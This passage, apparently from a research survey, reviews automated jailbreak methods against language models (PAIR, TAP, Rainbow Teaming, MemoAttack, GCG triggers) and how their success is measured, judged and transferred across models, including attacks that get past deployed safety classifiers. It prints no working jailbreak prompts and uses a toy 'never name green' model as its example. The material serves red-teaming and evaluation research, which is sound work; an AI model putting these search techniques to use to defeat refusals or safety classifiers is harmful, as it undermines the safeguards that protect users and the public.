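Off-topic prompts are a common problem in this kind of search. An attacker model that keeps getting refused can drift towards an easier question, such as asking the model trained never to name green about the colour of the sky. The target answers fully, but the answer is useless. Huang and colleagues found that several methods that restate, split up or repeatedly refine a request did much worse in their retest than in the original studies. They attribute this partly to drift, because a judge that checks only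 whether the target answered willingly will count off-topic answers as successes.

To measure the effect of each addition, Mehrotra and colleagues removed them one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target.

| Version | Success rate | Average calls to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Removing the filter lowered the success rate because only ten prompts are kept each round. Without the filter, off-topic prompts can fill all ten places.

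The result for branching is less clear. A version without branches makes far fewer calls, so Mehrotra and colleagues ran it 40 times per goal and counted the goal as a success if any run succeeded. If the average of 33.1 calls covers all 40 runs, a failed run made fewer than two of its ten allowed calls on average, probably because a run with one prompt per round ends as soon as the filter removes that prompt. Much of the drop to 48% may therefore come from pruning when each round had only one prompt.

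TAP did better than PAIR on all nine targets in the main comparison, which used 50 AdvBench goals. Here are five of them.

| Target | TAP: success | TAP: calls | PAIR: success | PAIR: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

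These averages seem to include failed goals, so they are not comparable with the counts that Chao and colleagues published. On the GPT models, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR with fewer calls. On Claude 3 Opus, it used twice as many calls as PAIR, which may explain part of its lead. Llama 2 resisted the fluent requests of both methods well, but GCG, which searches using the model's gradients, succeeded for 54% of goals.

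### Rainbow Teaming: an archive of different attacks

PAIR and TAP stop at the first success, so a developer learns little from them about what else might work. Running either again may not help much, because a search scored only on harmfulness can keep selecting one family of attack (*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, 2026). PAIR gives some evidence of this. It uses three sets of instructions, each built on a different style of persuasion, and one set accounted for 82 of its 88 successes on Vicuna.

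In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) search for prompts that are varied as well as effective. Their archive is a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, and each of its 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The idea comes from MAP-Elites, an older method for finding many good solutions instead of one.

In each round, the software picks a random prompt from the archive and a different cell as the target, favouring cells whose prompts are still weak. An attacker model, given a few examples, rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's category and then to fit its style. The software discards the result if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, it sends the new prompt to the target model, and a judge compares the reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell. The software keeps the prompt that drew the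 more unsafe reply.

Suppose the archive for the model trained never to name green has three subjects (grass, limes and traffic lights) and two styles (stories and riddles), so it has six cells. The software might take the story about grass and have the attacker model turn it into a riddle about limes. If the new riddle brings the target closer to saying "green" than the riddle already in that cell, the new one replaces the old one. The grass story stays in its own cell, whereas a search that kept only the highest-scoring prompt would have had to discard either the story or the new riddle.

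The judge compares replies instead of scoring them because language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare two replies than when they grade one. A fixed scale also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, scores can't show whether a new prompt is better.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the archive's cells held a working prompt for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% did for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures are not comparable with the success rates of PAIR and TAP, because they count cells rather than attempts and because the method writes its own requests, so it can end up with an easy one in each category.

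Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a version of Rainbow Teaming with set goals, using the 100 in JailbreakBench. It beat PAIR under both judges, but its success rate depended heavily on the judge. With Llama Guard as the judge, it succeeded on 41 goals, against 11 for PAIR with the same attacker model. With the benchmark's own judge, it succeeded on 7, against 1 for PAIR.

There is still a trade-off between success and variety. Removing the similarity check raised the share of prompts in the archive that worked from 92% to 99%, but the prompts shared much more of their wording because the attacker model had copied a few good ones into many cells.

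Coverage helps a developer diagnose a model, because a full grid shows which combinations of subject and style get past it. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) adds that labelled cells let defenders group similar failures and decide which to deal with first, which is hard to do with unlabelled strings.

The other is training. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 prompts in the remaining three. Their success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, with little change in the model's general ability. PAIR's success rate also fell, from 14% to zero, though the training included none of its prompts.

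They then ran the search again on the retrained model and filled 39% of the cells with working prompts. The training had helped a great deal, but testing only on saved prompts would have made the model look almost immune. Saved prompts become outdated, as handwritten templates do, so a developer who wants to know how safe a model is has to repeat the search after each round of training.

A full archive also gives no information about attacks that fit none of its cells. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which uses a similar grid to test models that grade reasoning, warns that its coverage figure applies only to the combinations searched. Rainbow Teaming uses ten styles chosen by people, so it is good at finding new prompts in known styles but less likely to find a new style. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* groups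 prompts by their text as the search goes on, instead of using a preset grid.

### Keeping a memory across goals

PAIR and TAP discard their records after each goal, so the attacker model can't carry over anything it has learned about what the target tends to accept. Several later systems keep this information and use it on new goals.

*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemoAttack, a system that combines a tree search like TAP's with a memory that carries over from goal to goal. The system tracks how often each memory entry has helped. It mostly chooses entries with good records, sometimes tries those with short records, and retires those that stop working. This is still in-context learning, but the examples come from the whole history of the attack.

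The main evidence that the memory helps comes from a run of 400 AdvBench goals, attempted one after another against the open model Qwen3.5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted expansion attempts, the steps that add new prompts to the tree, with a limit of 80 per goal. The average fell from 19.74 over the first 50 goals to 10.92 over the last 50. The decline was not steady, but the average was clearly lower in the second half of the run (11.0) than in the first (17.3).

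Building the initial memory took another 1,145 attempts on 100 separate goals. In a test on 150 goals, the full system averaged 16.6 attempts per goal, compared with 40.7 for a version without the memory. At that rate, the memory would save as many attempts as it took to build after about 48 goals. Building it would be worthwhile for a developer who runs hundreds of tests on every new model, but not for an attacker with one request.

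The memory also raised the success rate in that test, from 72% to 93%. When the system chose memory entries at random, it succeeded on 79% of goals and needed 37.5 attempts on average, not much better than with no memory. Most of the benefit therefore came from selecting the right entries.

Some of the gain may be specific to the benchmark. Many AdvBench requests are similar (Chu and colleagues note that 24 concern bombs), so a system that stores earlier goals will later be given ones much like them. A more varied set of requests would be a harder test.

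MemoAttack succeeded on 93% to 97% of goals across Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.1, while TAP succeeded on 53% to 57%. TAP used a smaller tree than in its original tests. Its success rate across three random sets of 50 goals had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points on each model, whereas chance alone should give about 7. Something other than chance must have affected those runs, so the size of MemoAttack's lead is uncertain.

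Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not test whether a memory built on one model helps against another. They also left out the strongest closed models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, because this kind of search needs many calls.

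## How success is measured

Three studies measured PAIR's success rate on GPT-4. The paper that introduced PAIR reported 48%, Mehrotra and colleagues reported 60%, and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reported 34%. The studies differed in some combination of the goals, the judge and the version of GPT-4. Changing any of these can affect the success rate as much as switching to a different attack.

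### Attempts and goals

An ASR can measure the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester asks the model trained never to name green ten questions, 50 times each, and it says the word in 10 of the 500 attempts, spread across 6 of the questions. The ASR is then 2% per attempt (10/500) and 60% per goal (6/10). *HarmBench* averages over individual test prompts, while PAIR and TAP count goals.

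If every try on a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten tries, about 64% in fifty (1 − 0.98^50), and 87% in a hundred. The attack is equally effective per try in all three cases, so comparing two papers' success rates per goal requires knowing the query budget of each.

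*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) identifies a published comparison that gave one method more tries than the other. In that comparison, researchers reported a success rate on Llama 2 13B of 89% for their own method, which varies the settings the target uses to pick tokens, and 31% for GCG. They took the best of 392 replies per goal for their own method but a single reply for GCG. A goal with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

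The formula can mislead because real goals are not equally hard. Suppose the ASR per attempt is 20%. If a fifth of the goals always work and the rest never do, the ASR per goal stays at 20% however often the attacker tries. If every goal has a 20% chance per try, the ASR per goal is almost 100% after 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar shift when they sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, left the ASR per attempt at about 20% until the highest settings, but the ASR per goal rose because more of the goals now had some small chance of working.

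Repeating a plain request can even succeed about as often as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B the 160 questions from Chu and colleagues' study, unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single plain request and 88% for the best of their 17 methods, which had about 50 tries. The judges were not identical, and many of the questions are mild, but the extra tries may explain a good part of the attacks' apparent advantage.

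The effect also appears with plainly harmful requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak, at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running open models. None succeeded with one reply per request, but with 100 replies each, 50% of the requests had at least one success by their strictest judge, and about 42% did by an informal reading by hand. A fair test of an attack therefore gives the plain request as many tries as the attack gets.

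The number of replies each method is allowed can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed one reply per goal for a template that sets the request in a story, and up to 25 for a method that repeatedly rewords the request. The template succeeded on 32% of goals and the rewording method on 64%. When both were limited to five replies per goal, the template's success rate rose to 66% and the rewording method's fell to 16%. Some of that fall probably came from the rewording method having one starting point instead of five.

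HarmBench and JailbreakBench make the target always choose its most likely next token. This makes results repeatable but misses weaknesses that repeated sampling would reveal. HarmBench also fixes the length of the target's replies at 512 tokens, because changing the length alone could shift an ASR by up to 30% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases.

### Sampling error

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 50 goals. The observed rate is 80%, but a different 50 goals of the same kind would have given a somewhat different number. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. With observed rate r, n goals and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

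(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1−r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For r = 0.8 and n = 50, this gives 0.779 ± 0.109, or about 67% to 89%. A rival method with 35 successes would have an interval of 56% to 81%, so the test gives little reason to prefer either method. Many comparisons in this field use 50 goals.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in a single run, and it assumes the goals are independent. It doesn't account for variation between repeated runs of the whole attack, which few studies measure, or for errors by the judge.

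### Judges

Searching replies for refusal phrases, such as common apologies, takes the least compute. A reply counts as a success if it contains none of the phrases, so nonsense and answers to other questions also pass. A classifier trained on labelled replies also takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, but it may fail on replies unlike those in its training data. A model grader is a general language model with written instructions for scoring. Human judgment is the standard for checking the other methods, though people are slow and sometimes lack the expertise to tell whether a dangerous answer is correct.

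Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts, who agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The test set had 200 replies to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. The judges' error rates imply that 110 of the 300 (37%) were real jailbreaks. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the 300 that each judge would have reported as jailbreaks.

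| Judge | Failures counted as successes | Successes missed | Share reported (true share 37%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 64.2% | 9.1% | 74% |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% | 49% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 10.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 10.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B with instructions | 11.6% | 5.5% | 42% |

Counting every response without a known refusal phrase as a successful attack gives twice the true success rate, and Llama Guard detects so few successes that its estimate is just over half the true rate. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B as the judge for their benchmark. It was about as accurate as GPT-4, and its weights are public, so no company can change the judge between one study and the next.

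A rubric breaks the verdict into parts. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a model decide whether the reply is a refusal and then rate how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

A refusal scores 0. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5. A vague or incoherent reply scores close to 0 even if the target did not refuse.

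Souly and colleagues checked this rubric and eight other automatic judges against 1,361 replies, each labelled by five people. On a scale from 0 to 1, checking for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, and the rubric overrated them by 0.01. Checking for refusal phrases also tended to reverse people's ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 (a correlation of −0.39), while the rubric's ranking was close to theirs (0.85). HarmBench's classifier did nearly as well as the rubric, with a bias of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.82. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues found it much less accurate in their own test, largely because it flagged many of the harmless examples.

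How well a judge agrees with people depends on its design as well as on the model that runs it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six designs on the same model. The two that agreed best with people, the StrongREJECT rubric and JADES, both divide the question into parts. JADES splits each harmful request into smaller criteria and adds up the scores. Designs that relied mainly on a single overall verdict did worse.

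An attack's measured success rate can vary widely with the judging method. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data. Across three models, its success rate was 96.0% when they judged replies by checking for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a model following the StrongREJECT rubric. The attack ranked first of eight under the first two methods and last under the rubric. They also read the 50 Vicuna replies that a scoring model had picked as best and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

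One judge can be stricter than another on some attacks and more lenient on others. The same trained classifier gave the story template a success rate of 0%, while the rubric gave it 37.3%. Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of success. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the harmful task, even if the resulting code doesn't work, because its purpose is to test the target's safety training separately from its ability. Souly and colleagues measure whether the attacker got anything useful. Both definitions are reasonable, but a paper has to state which one its ASR uses.

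### What a judge's errors do to the rate

If the true success rate is s, and the judge catches a share c of the successes and miscounts a share f of the failures, the rate it reports will on average be

c × s + f × (1 − s)

Suppose the true success rate is 10%, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but mislabels 5% of failures as successes. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.135, or 13.5%. A third of the measured successes are false, because failures are nine times as common as successes and even a small error rate on them produces many false positives. If the target never complied, the measured rate would still be 5%.

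A researcher who knows c and f can calculate the true success rate as s = (reported rate − f)/(c − f). Here, s = (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.10. The correction works only if c and f are the same for the study's replies as for the replies used to check the judge.

A judge's error rates often differ between targets, which can make equal attack success rates (ASRs) look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each target's replies correctly. If it catches 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes on one target, it reports an ASR of 60%. If those rates are 76% and 16% on the other, it reports 46%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified a safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. Because overall accuracy can hide these differences,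 researchers need to check the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack.

False successes matter more when the attacker can try repeatedly. If the judge independently mislabels 5% of failed attempts as successes and the attacker has 50 tries per goal, the attack will appear to succeed on about 92% of goals (1 − 0.95^50) even if the target never complies. Real errors tend to repeat on similar replies, so the inflation is usually smaller, but a judge that seems accurate on single replies may still be too inaccurate when the attacker has many tries.

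A search that uses the judge's scores can also exploit the judge's mistakes. HarmBench therefore supplies a second classifier for use during an attack and reserves the main one for the final score. The two classifiers made 51 and 41 errors on the same 600 or so labelled replies, 26 of them in common, so using separate classifiers reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. JailbreakBench forbids attackers from using its final judge.

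### The standard sets of goals

AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG. It has about 500 harmful strings, which the target model must reproduce exactly for the attack to succeed, and about 500 harmful requests, for which any attempt to comply counts as success. Earlier adversarial benchmarks mostly tested whether an attack could make a model fail at a particular task, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. AdvBench gave researchers a common set of goals, and most methods in this field have used its requests.

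AdvBench's main fault is repetition. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) scored the similarity between its requests, with a maximum of 1. More than 45% of the requests had a near-copy scoring 0.95 or above. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. *HarmBench* reports that AdvBench contains 58 different behaviours.

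Duplicate requests make results look more precise than they are. An 80% success rate on 520 independent goals has a 95% interval of 76% to 83%. If the set contains only 58 different goals, the interval is about 68% to 88%. Many researchers use a subset of 50 requests without the duplicates, which avoids overstating the precision but doesn't increase it.

Golchin and Wetter also object to the wording of the requests, which name the crime openly and often mention avoiding capture. Someone with a real harmful purpose would seldom write this way. A target can refuse such requests by reacting to a few words, so its refusals are weaker evidence of how it would treat a more discreet attacker.

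HarmBench has 510 behaviours: 200 ordinary requests, 100 for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of background material, and 110 that come with an image. Of these, 100 are for developing attacks and 410 are for the final test. Earlier studies had used at least nine incompatible evaluation methods, so HarmBench fixes the length of replies and the judge. The background passages make the requests more specific, so that a target's answer could provide something a web search would not. In a small check, one researcher spent ten minutes looking for an answer to each of 20 requests, and found answers to half of the requests from AdvBench but to none of those with background passages.

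HarmBench still has some repetition. Golchin and Wetter classed 16% of it as duplicates at the 0.85 threshold, compared with 3.5% of a matching sample of mathematics problems. HarmBench also counts a flawed attempt as a success, so a high ASR does not mean the attacker got a working answer.

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests, 55 of them new and the rest from older sets. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues publish the prompts, replies and verdicts behind each entry so that others can check the results, and they record how many calls and tokens each attack used. They also pair every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, because a target that refused everything would have a misleading ASR of 0%. Llama 2 7B, which resists most attacks well, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%.

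With only 100 goals, a measured success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. The benchmark's rules don't let attackers change the system prompt or write the start of the model's reply, so it leaves out attacks that some APIs allow. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues add that developers might reasonably disagree about whether a model should answer some of the harmless requests.

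Souly and colleagues released their rubric with a benchmark, StrongREJECT, which contains 313 requests in six categories. They wrote 70% of the requests and selected the rest from earlier sets. Many of these sets contained requests that no model could answer or that most models would answer anyway. For example, one includes a request for a diagnosis that doesn't list any symptoms. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the major developers' models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less.

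That last condition makes replies easy to grade and safe to publish. It also means a good answer gives an attacker little they couldn't find with a search engine, so the benchmark is better for comparing attacks than for estimating danger. Souly and colleagues warn that 313 requests are too few to certify a model as safe, and that companies' rules change. OpenAI, for example, has dropped its ban on military uses.

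### Whether the reply is any use

Even a judge with a good rubric may not know whether a dangerous answer is correct, and Souly and colleagues found early signs that jailbreaks make answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model without safety training, and to ordinary exam questions given to GPT-4o. Neither model had any reason to refuse, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower answer quality the most.

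Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with a stand-in much like the model trained never to name green. They made models refuse biology and mathematics questions with known answers, then used jailbreaks to get answers and checked whether they were correct. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse by using a system prompt or fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded harmless maths problems to mention dangerous things, which triggered the model's own safety training. As a control, they reworded the same problems to mention harmless things such as unicorns, and kept only those the model could still solve.

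They define the jailbreak tax as

(B − J)/B

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the tax is one third. Leaving out refusals separates the quality of the answers from the success rate.

The jailbreak tax, the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, varied widely between methods and reached 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally scored 94% on school mathematics, and PAIR's tax of 91% implies that the model scored only about 8% under that attack. PAIR's attacker model had instructions to leave the question unchanged, so a garbled question should not be the main cause. Many-shot jailbreaking barely reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

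Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between a method's success rate and its tax, so the success rate can't be used to estimate the tax. Suppose one method gets answers to 95% of questions but only 10% of those answers are right, while another gets answers to 20% of questions and 90% are right. The first method yields correct answers to 9.5% of all questions and the second to 18%, despite its much lower ASR. Many-shot jailbreaking resembled the second method on the biology questions, where it succeeded less than 20% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B but reduced accuracy only slightly.

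This study compared Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the larger models did not have a lower tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Working at Anthropic, they applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology, and gave the resulting prompts to five Claude models. For each combination, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

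| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of accuracy lost | 33.1% | 7.7% |
| Average drop in percentage points | 20.4 | 7.1 |

Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that disguise the text, which the weaker models often could not read. Even strong models lost more accuracy on questions that take several steps of reasoning. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. The strongest automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested got 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifiers on three models, and reduced those models' accuracy by less than 5%.

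The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both found that some attacks caused almost no loss. The largest losses in the 2025 study came from PAIR and TAP, which use an attacker model to rewrite the prompt. Zhu and colleagues used only jailbreaks that fill a fixed structure without an attacker model, so they did not test whether PAIR and TAP still cause such large losses on newer targets. They also picked the best of ten phrasings, which would reduce the measured loss if an awkward phrasing had caused part of it.

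The studies may disagree about capability because they varied different things. The three Llama models are different sizes from one generation, while the Claude models span several releases and include one that reasons at length before it answers. That reasoning could help a model recover the question from a confusing prompt. It is also possible that the trend holds only for disguised text, which takes skill to read.

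Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's capability when arguing that the model is safe. This seems right, since an attacker needs only one jailbreak that leaves the model nearly as capable. The results are less certain outside their setting because they tested a single family of models and assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of their 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers. In an early trial on a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average, so tests on single questions may understate the loss in more ambitious uses.

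### Cost and diversity

The resources an attack uses include calls to the target, tokens, calls to any attacker model or judge, computing time and money. Someone attacking through an API may care most about calls to the target, because each one costs money and gives the developer another chance to notice. Someone using a local model may care only about time. JailbreakBench lists 34 calls and 12,000 tokens per goal for PAIR on Vicuna, and 17 million tokens for GCG.

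These totals can leave out the preparation. JailbreakBench also lists a random search attack that needs only 2 calls per goal on Vicuna, but that figure excludes the calls, possibly many, that its inventors used to find the starting string and improve the template. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of success against budget, which would let readers compare attacks at any budget.

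Diversity matters because very different weaknesses can produce the same ASR. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should report how success varies across versions of an attack, not just the rate for one. If nine variants of a template each succeed on 5% of goals and the tenth succeeds on 95%, the average is 14%, and a developer who blocks the tenth has fixed most of the problem. If all ten each succeed on 14%, the average is the same, but blocking any one of them achieves little.

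Counts of unique prompts, like those for FLIRT, overstate variety, and measures of how far apart prompts are in meaning depend on the model used to measure them. Another measure of diversity is how much an attacker gains from having several methods. Souly and colleagues found that the best single jailbreak of the 37 averaged 0.74 out of 1 on GPT-4o. Choosing the best jailbreak for each request raised the average to 0.95. Some of that gain probably comes from picking replies that the judge overrated, but much of it seems to come from the methods succeeding on different requests. Separate success rates for each method would not show this.

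## Whether prompts found on one model work on another

Researchers use the word "transfer" for three different things:

- **A prompt on a new model.** A string that makes one model name green also works on a model from another company. This matters most to an attacker who can't search on the target itself.
- **A prompt on a new goal.** A string found with a question about grass also works on the same model with a question about limes.
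- **A procedure on a new model.** A method such as PAIR starts again on another target and writes new prompts for it, so no prompt moves between the models.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati et al., 2025) uses "inter-model transfer" for success on a new model and "intra-model transfer" for success on a new goal. A trigger can do very well on new goals and still fail on every new model.

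Averages can hide a lot of variation between models. Suppose a tester finds three triggers elsewhere and tries each on four models trained never to name green. These success rates are invented:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger A | 30% | 25% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Trigger B | 95% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Trigger C | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

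Trigger A has a moderate chance of working on any model, while trigger B almost always works on one model and never works on two others. If the tester reports only the best trigger for each model, the average success rate rises to 60%, although no single trigger does that well across the models.

### The triggers of 2023

The belief that triggers transfer easily comes mostly from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the GCG paper by Zou, Wang and colleagues. GCG searches for a string that makes a model likely to start its reply by agreeing to the request, because a model that starts to comply usually continues. To find strings that work widely, the researchers scored each candidate on 25 AdvBench requests and several open models at once.

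They made two triggers on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on the Vicuna models plus two Guanaco models. They then tested the triggers on closed models with 388 other AdvBench requests.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna triggers | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco trigger | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
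| Any of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The most striking numbers are in the last row, which counts a goal as a success if any of the three triggers, or a longer string made from them, worked. PaLM 2 also gave eight replies to each prompt, so its 66.0% reflects up to 32 tries per goal.

The results were uneven even in 2023. Adding the Guanaco models to the search made the trigger much more successful on Claude Instant 1 but slightly less successful on GPT-4, and nothing worked on Claude 2 more than about 2% of the time.

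Triggers transferred much better to new requests. A trigger made on Vicuna 7B with 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests to the same model, and one made on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 84%.

### A wider test on open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, ran GCG on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, made three triggers with each, and tried them on 13 open models. They used 25 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid near-duplicates, with Llama Guard as the judge. Because some models answer harmful requests without any attack, they measured only what the trigger added:

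ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the trigger − ASR without it)

A model that answers 20% of the requests without the trigger and 30% with it has a ΔASR of 10 percentage points. The test used the same 25 requests as the search, which should have favoured the attack.

Some triggers worked on MPT, Koala and the smaller Guanaco model. On six other models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the average ΔASR was close to zero whichever models the triggers came from. The developers of those six had used preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements of which replies are better. The other models had mostly learned to refuse by imitating example replies. Triggers from two other automated attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, transferred just as poorly to those six models.

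Several differences between the studies might explain their disagreement. The 2023 study measured success by checking for refusal phrases, which tends to overcount successes. Search length may also matter. Zou and colleagues found that success on closed models rose during the first half of a 500-step search and then began to fall, as the trigger became too specialised to the models it came from. The searches by Meade and colleagues averaged about 1,730 steps.

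To check, Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with random AdvBench requests, 500 steps and the old judge. Their results were similar to the 2023 study's on Vicuna, MPT and the smaller Guanaco model, but the prompts did not transfer to Llama 2 7B. They note that the earlier study gave no transfer figure for that model. They conclude that the studies disagree because theirs covered a wider range of models.

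That is convincing for Llama 2, which resisted the triggers even under the original conditions. It is less certain for Gemma and Starling, which were not in the repeat, so the longer search may have somewhat reduced transfer to those two models.

Preference optimisation doesn't fully explain the resistance either. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, which was trained this way, but found little transfer to GPT-4. They also trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters by preference optimisation, and GCG broke it as quickly as a version trained by imitation. They suspect this was because the model was too small or had too little training data.

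Some triggers may have transferred poorly because they barely worked even on the model they were made on. Triggers made on Llama 2 13B had an average ΔASR of only 4 points on that model. Triggers also did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 in either direction.

Triggers did, however, transfer to new requests. Those that succeeded on the models trained by imitation also worked on four other sets of harmful requests, though less well on one. On the four models that Meade and colleagues examined most closely, the triggers worked better on new AdvBench requests than on those used in the search. Ball and colleagues even found triggers that failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others.

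### Carrying prompts from open models to closed ones

Later studies mostly used fluent prompts instead of gibberish. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) took prompts that had succeeded on four open models and sent them unchanged to five closed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable, and OpenAI's o3-mini was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of at most 34%.

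Prompts found on Llama 3.1 8B transferred best. This model was also the hardest of the four to attack, and Nahin and colleagues suggest that a resistant source forces the search to produce stronger prompts. Another possible reason is that the successful Llama prompts cover mainly the easier goals, which would raise their success rate on any target. In the setting that produced the 34%, the search succeeded on only 46.5% of goals with Llama 3.1, compared with more than 90% with each of the others. The 34% excludes the goals on which the search failed, and counting those as failures would reduce it to about 16%.

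Other studies support the idea that prompts transfer better from resistant models to vulnerable ones. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports this pattern among open models. It also reports that prompts from an open model had low success on two Claude models, averaging no more than 16.2%. Ball and colleagues found the same pattern with GCG triggers, which transferred better from Llama 3.2 1B to the less resistant Qwen 2.5 3B than in the other direction.

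*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used prompts found on one open model, Qwen2.5 14B, against many target models. The table compares the prompts that went into the search with those that came out, using averages over two versions of the search. The paper gives no rates for the starting prompts on the closed models.

| Target | Starting prompts | After the search on Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
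| Gemma 3 9B | 15.7% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 41.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.1% | 44.4% |
| Yi 6B | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35.4% | 60.6% |
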